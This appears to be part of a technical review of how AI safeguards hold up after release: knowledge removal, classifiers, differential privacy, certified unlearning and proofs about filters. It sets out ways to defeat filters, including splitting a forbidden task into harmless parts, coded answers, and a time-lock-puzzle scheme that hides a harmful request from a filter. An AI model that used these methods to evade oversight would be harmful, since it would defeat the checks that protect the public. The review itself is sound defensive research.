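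The benefit of removing knowledge from a model should shrink sooner in some subjects than in others. A model that guesses wrongly about software can run the program, see the error and try again within seconds, whereas a wrong guess about a virus may come to light only in a laboratory weeks later. Removal may therefore be more useful for biology than for hacking, although Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people build or modify harmful biological AI tools. These are only arguments so far. An experiment would have to measure how much more time and computing a model that can search and reason at length needs after removal, and how much accuracy it loses.

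### Whether the two kinds of safeguard fail together

Developers often recommend combining safeguards because an attack that works on one may not work on another. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same attacks. Suppose one safeguard misses 5% of attacks and another misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both fail on 1% of attacks. If every attack that beats the first also beats the second, both fail on 5%, and the second adds nothing. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an attacker will look for a prompt that defeats both.

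Sharma and colleagues' automated test gives the clearest evidence on how a trained safeguard and a run-time one work together. The model's own refusals let through 86% of attempts, and adding classifiers reduced this to 4.4%, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attempts that had beaten the refusals. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic, responding to a claimed bypass of Fable 5, said the classifiers are separate from the model and keep working after someone overcomes the model's refusals. But the automated test didn't measure the classifiers alone, so it doesn't show how much the refusals contributed. Cunningham and colleagues take the earlier work to show that the whole system's strength depends largely on the classifier's, which suggests that the refusals added little.

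Cunningham and colleagues measured whether two filters made the same mistakes. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the scores from a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the larger of the two classifiers also stopped more attacks than combining the classifiers with each other, and used less computation. They chose the weights for each pair on the test exchanges, which slightly inflates the results, although equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair. This is good evidence for combining different kinds of filter, but both kinds tested here act at inference.

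The main reason to combine knowledge removal with filtering is that each makes the other's typical failure less useful to an attacker. If dangerous knowledge has been removed from a model, an attacker has to supply it in the conversation, where the filter can check it. An attacker who gets past the filter without supplying that knowledge reaches a model that can provide less of the dangerous information.

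The combined attack that defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance* included fine-tuning, so it is little evidence about a user who can only send prompts. A more relevant experiment would give the same red-teamers four versions of one model, with neither removal nor a filter, with each alone, and with both. Without such an experiment, any estimate of the size of the benefit is a guess.

Removing knowledge during training might interfere with probes at inference. A model that never learned virology may not represent dangerous virology clearly enough for a probe to detect it. A host that uses a probe to decide which exchanges to send to a larger classifier could then miss some of the documents that removal forces an attacker to supply. The host would need to test the probe on the model after removal, or run a separate classifier trained on the subject over all the traffic, which would take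 more compute.

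## What can be guaranteed after release

Red-teaming and relearning tests show how well a safeguard resisted the attacks that were tried. A developer who publishes weights also has to worry about untried attacks, and only a proof can cover those. Some gradient methods and filters come with proofs, but these cover less than the word "guarantee" suggests. The strongest proofs concern the data that went into a model rather than what the model can do.

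### Four meanings of "guarantee"

Exact properties of the training procedure are guaranteed by construction. For example, when Roland and colleagues leave a module out of a batch, the batch does not update that module. This guarantee is narrow, since other parameters may still learn the batch's subject.

A local bound holds only near one point, as with gradient projection, which protects the alignment loss for one small step at a time.

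A statistical theorem limits how much a factor such as a single training document can change the probability of any outcome. The limit holds against every possible attack, provided the developer trained the model exactly as the theorem assumes.

Tests of resistance to attack measure the effort that the best attack so far has needed, such as the 92 million tokens of biology text that undid SGTM on Wikipedia, and a later attack may need less. The result also depends on the rules of the test. When Hossain and colleagues let attacks lower a model's general score by up to 20% instead of 10%, they found more harmful versions of several models.

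### Differentially private training

The clearest theorem for a method that acts only on gradients comes from differential privacy, which developers normally use to protect personal data. The aim is to make every possible outcome of training almost equally likely whether or not any one record was in the dataset. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, give the standard definition. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and any set of outcomes *O*,

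Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + δ

The probabilities come from randomness in the training itself. A small ε means strong protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

The usual method, DP-SGD, picks each batch at random and computes a separate gradient for every record. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit *C* to length *C*, sums the gradients, and adds random noise in proportion to *C*. The forward pass is unchanged. With *C* = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. No record, however unusual, can shift the sum by more than 1, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect.

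Nothing done to the model after release can weaken this protection unless it uses the private data again. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this post-processing invariance. Let *f* be any deterministic calculation that starts from the finished weights *M*(*D*). The result *f*(*M*(*D*)) falls in a set *O* exactly when *M*(*D*) falls in the set of weights that *f* maps into *O*. The definition already covers that set of weights, so the same ε and δ apply. If *f* involves random choices, the argument holds for each choice and therefore on average. The guarantee therefore holds under fine-tuning on other data, distillation into a new network or a long search for hostile prompts, regardless of the attacker's computing power.

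DP-SGD defends against someone who holds the model's parameters. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) treats this strength as a drawback for hosted models, which expose only their outputs. In an open-weight release, users do hold the parameters, so DP-SGD defends against the right threat.

*VaultGemma* (2025), a technical report from Google, describes an open-weight model with one billion parameters, pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. Its privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since *e*² is about 7.4, an outcome that would have a one-in-a-million chance if a given sequence were left out of training has at most about a 7.4-in-a-million chance if it is included.

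The privacy guarantee required a lot of computation and made the model less capable. Each of the 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences, for a total of roughly 53 trillion tokens. The finished model answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. In their announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) compare its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

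### Why privacy does not certify a missing capability

The definition protects one record. To see what it implies for *k* records, remove them one at a time and apply the definition at each step. With δ = 0, every step multiplies the bound by *e*^ε, so *k* records give

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^(*k*ε) · Pr[*M*(*D* without the *k* records) ∈ *O*]

For ε = 1 and ten documents, the factor is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. Adding those documents could therefore raise the chance of an outcome from one in a million to 2.2%. With fourteen documents, the factor exceeds a million, and the theorem no longer limits how likely that outcome could become.

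A dangerous subject takes up far more than fourteen documents. Roland and colleagues' 40 million tokens of virology would make about 39,000 sequences of VaultGemma's length. To keep the combined factor for all of them to 2.7, a developer would need an ε of about 1/39,000 per sequence. The theorem applies equally to all records, so that setting would limit the influence of any other 39,000 sequences just as much, and the model would hardly learn any subject of that size.

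Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn what many records have in common. As a result, Sinha and McKenna write, VaultGemma essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally provide a fact that appears in many.

Repetition weakens the protection even for exact wording. Google tested about a million training samples and found no memorised text. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested harder cases, about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in a large public dataset. Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model with a similar training recipe. Both results are compatible with the theorem. VaultGemma's training mixture could include a document up to seven times. Each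 copy counts as a separate record, so seven copies at ε = 2 give a factor of about 1.2 million.

The theorem also covers only the analysed algorithm, and the code may differ slightly from it. Many programs divide the noisy sum of gradients by the batch size or the dataset size, a step that the usual analysis omits. Either number can depend on whether the record was included, so dividing by it can leak information. Wang and colleagues audited four published implementations, not including VaultGemma, on small datasets and found that all four leaked more than the usual analysis allows.

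### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning uses the same mathematics to remove data after training. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah et al., 2025) compares the unlearned model with the result of a reference procedure that never had access to the data to be forgotten. The probability of any outcome under either procedure must be at most *e*^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ.

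Here a single ε covers the whole forget set, however many documents it contains, so the certificate is much closer to what safety requires. If two models are nearly indistinguishable, the same attack on both gives nearly indistinguishable results, even when the attack is fine-tuning on the forget data. An attacker would therefore get about as far with the certified model as with one that had never trained on those data. A relearning test can show this only for the attacks it includes.

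The simplest certified method limits the norm of the model's weight vector to *C*₀ and adds random noise to every weight. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula requires noise of about 9.7*C*₀ per weight. In a model with a million parameters, a typical weight is at most about *C*₀/1,000, so the noise would be nearly ten thousand times larger than the weight and would destroy the model.

Koloskova and colleagues instead spread the noise over many steps of fine-tuning on retain data, with clipped gradients. The variance of the noise at each of *T* steps is

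σ² = 9 log(1/δ) · (*C*₀ + *C*₁γ*T*)² / (ε²*T*)

where *C*₁ is the clipping limit and γ the learning rate. Summed over all the steps, this is no less noise than the single dose. The advantage is that training can repair some of the damage as it goes along. Their proof makes no assumption about the shape of the loss, so unlike most earlier ones it applies to ordinary neural networks.

The certificate still applies only to chosen training examples, and Koloskova and colleagues distinguish their work from methods that try to remove a whole topic. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) makes clear that "certified" means closeness to the reference, not success in any particular audit. Like a filtered model, a certified model may still have learned whatever virology is in the retain data. The developer must also be able to list the forget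 data, so the proof does not cover dangerous documents that nobody labelled.

One could try to certify directly that a concept is missing. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for image generators by calculating an upper limit on how often a removed concept reappears. The limit combines measured failure rates with margins for sampling error and for mistakes by the classifiers that score the images. But the limit applies to the average over sampled prompts. If 1,000 random prompts produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, and an attacker would look for the prompts that fail.

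### What outsiders can verify

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting a published model's weights cannot confirm a developer's claim to have removed the influence of certain documents. A training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch, so two examples with gradients of 1 and 3 produce the same step as two others with gradients of 2 and 2. Training with a document can therefore produce the same weights as training without it.

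A training log doesn't by itself prove that a model was trained without a document. A verifier can rerun any step from the saved weights and the listed batch, and accept it if the result is close enough to the logged one. But a dishonest developer can replace each batch in the real log that contains the document with one that gives nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so someone has to audit it. They apply this to certified methods too, because a proof about an algorithm doesn't help an outsider who can't tell whether the developer ran it.

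Forging a log is harder in practice than this suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the small numerical differences that appear when someone repeats the same training step. Existing forgeries often left errors several orders of magnitude larger, so a careful verifier would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen example almost never works as a forgery, though someone could still engineer one. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it ran a procedure without revealing the data, and adds protection against two known forging methods.

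All of this helps an auditor with access to a log or a cryptographic proof. People who download weights usually have neither, so the original argument still applies to them. They also can't tell from an ordinary-looking file whether a developer routed gradient updates from virology data to certain neurons during training and then deleted those neurons.

They can, however, run a relearning test. This is often the more useful check for safety, because it doesn't matter which document taught a model something dangerous.

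### A filter with a proof

Some inference-time defences have exact guarantees too. Erase-and-check, for example, protects against prompts that add a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request. Before passing on a prompt, the serving code checks it with a safety filter, then erases up to *d* tokens from the end, one at a time, checking again after each. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

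Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker appends up to *d* tokens to it. One of the shortened versions is then the original request, so the filter flags it and the attack fails. This holds whichever tokens the attacker chose and however much computing went into the search.

The guarantee holds only if the filter flags the original request. It does not cover a rewording that the filter misses or an addition longer than *d* tokens. The method also produces more false alarms. With *d* = 20 it runs 21 checks, so a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of texts could block up to 2.1% of harmless prompts. If the attacker can insert the extra tokens anywhere in the prompt, the serving code has to check every combination of erased tokens. A 100-token prompt with up to five erased has about 79 million versions. Like any other filter, erase-and-check works only while someone runs it.

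### Arguments that filters cannot work

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, offer three arguments against filters that judge the meaning of text, each with its own premises.

The first uses Rice's theorem. If a text describes a program that may use unlimited memory, and the rule for blocking the text depends on what the program does, then no algorithm can apply the rule correctly to every program. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, although virus detection shows how hard the practical problem is. The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious filter that blocks every program it can't show to be safe, but such a filter would block many harmless programs too.

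The second argument, about coded answers, applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it, and that the filter's only input is the answer. Any answer could then be a forbidden text in some code, so the filter must either allow every answer or block them all.

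This theorem's weak point is its assumption about what the filter can read. The model has to get the code from somewhere, usually the prompt, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't cover a filter that checks the prompt and answer together. Several of Anthropic's newer classifiers do that. Such a filter still has to work out what a complicated set of encoding instructions would do, which is the problem raised by the first argument.

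The third argument is that a user can split a forbidden task into harmless parts. Someone who wants software that secretly records typing might ask in one conversation for an email inviting people to download a file, in another for a function that logs keystrokes, and in a third for a function that emails a file. This works if every part is acceptable on its own, the user knows how to assemble the parts, and the filter checks each conversation separately. In the extreme case, a model with only two permitted answers could still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, 1,000 characters would take 8,000 requests, and a host that tracks accounts has a good chance of noticing. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring, which are standard in computer security.

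In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to prove a different kind of result. Their attack hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt using a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is slow for everyone except the person who set it. The solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes.

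With *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Together they raise 2 to the power 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip them by dividing 1,024 by 6 × 10, which leaves a remainder of 4, and calculating 2⁴, which is 16. With enormous primes and billions of squarings, the shortcut is still quick, but the assumption is that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

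The attacker encrypts the harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits, and the attacker uses these digits in place of random choices when writing an ordinary prompt. If "The" and "A" were equally likely first words, for example, 0 could stand for "The" and 1 for "A". The target model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

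Each premise leaves a host some room:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. A filter with as much computing power could solve the puzzle, but Ball and colleagues ask why a host with such a filter would still need the untrusted model.
- The filter can't read the model's weights or activations. Probes are therefore outside the theorem. The decrypted request has to exist somewhere in the model's computation, and a probe might detect it there, though nobody has proved that one would.
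- The target model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, and Ball and colleagues admit that theirs is contrived. A host that trained its own model has less to fear from this than a company that puts a filter around someone else's.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter must let most of them through. A service that accepts only a short list of approved prompts escapes the theorem but loses most of its usefulness.
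- Time-lock puzzles exist. Quantum computers would break the version described here, but there are candidates that might survive them.

If the model cooperates with the attacker, using a shared secret key or a public key, even a filter slower than the model provably fails, as long as the filter can't break the encryption.

Their theorem on output filters allows the filter more computing power than the model, but it assumes that harm is very hard to recognise from the answer. Their example is a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for a known weapon are probably closer to that easier case.

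Ball and colleagues prove that no fast external filter works for every possible model. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, but their theorems don't show that filters must fail on a particular model that nobody designed to evade them. The theorems are also compatible with Anthropic's record of one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. That record measures how much effort an attack took, and further testing couldn't prove that the filters always work.

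### Who controls each safeguard after release

Releasing a model changes how long its safeguards last and who can act on them. In the table, "removed knowledge" means data filtering, or gradient routing followed by deletion. "Trained behaviour" includes refusals, inoculation and unlearning that only suppresses knowledge. "Run-time controls" are switchable modules, steering, probes and filters.

| Safeguard | Release | What persists | Who can switch it off | Repair after release | Who can check it |
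|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed knowledge | Hosted | The gap in knowledge | Nobody, but users can supply facts in prompts | Host replaces the model | Host; outsiders through prompts |
| Removed knowledge | Hosted fine-tuning | The gap, until training data fill it | Customers, if the host accepts their data | Host replaces the model or withdraws the tuned version | Host; customers through relearning tests |
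| Removed knowledge | Open-weight | The gap, until training data fill it | Anyone with enough data and computing | Not in existing copies | Anyone can attack it; proof needs training records |
| Trained behaviour | Hosted | The behaviour | Users who find a jailbreak, while it works | Host retrains or replaces the model | Host; outsiders through prompts |
| Trained behaviour | Hosted fine-tuning | Often only part of it | Customers, sometimes by accident | Host retrains or withdraws the tuned version | Host and customer |
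| Trained behaviour | Open-weight | The behaviour, until someone trains it away | Anyone, often cheaply | Not in existing copies | Anyone |
| Gradient projection during customers' training | Hosted | Not used | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Gradient projection during customers' training | Hosted fine-tuning | Its effect on the tuned weights | Host | Host changes it for later jobs | Host, or an auditor of the training |
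| Gradient projection during customers' training | Open-weight | Nothing in later training | Anyone, by training without it | No | Whoever runs the training |
| Differentially private training | Hosted | The limit on each record's influence | Nobody, unless training reuses the record | Host retrains the model | Auditors of the code and training run |
| Differentially private training | Hosted fine-tuning | The same limit, but not for the customer's data | Nobody, unless training reuses the record | Host retrains the model | Auditors of the code and training run |
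| Differentially private training | Open-weight | The same limit | Nobody, unless training reuses the record | Not in existing copies | Auditors; the weights alone are not enough |
| Run-time controls | Hosted | All of them, while the host runs them | Host; users may evade some | Often within hours or weeks | Host; outsiders through prompts |
| Run-time controls | Hosted fine-tuning | All of them, but steering and probes may need recalibrating | Host; customers may train around some | Often within hours or weeks | Host, on each tuned model |
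| Run-time controls | Open-weight | Only what the user chooses to run | Anyone | Only for users who install the update | Anyone, if the developer publishes the code |
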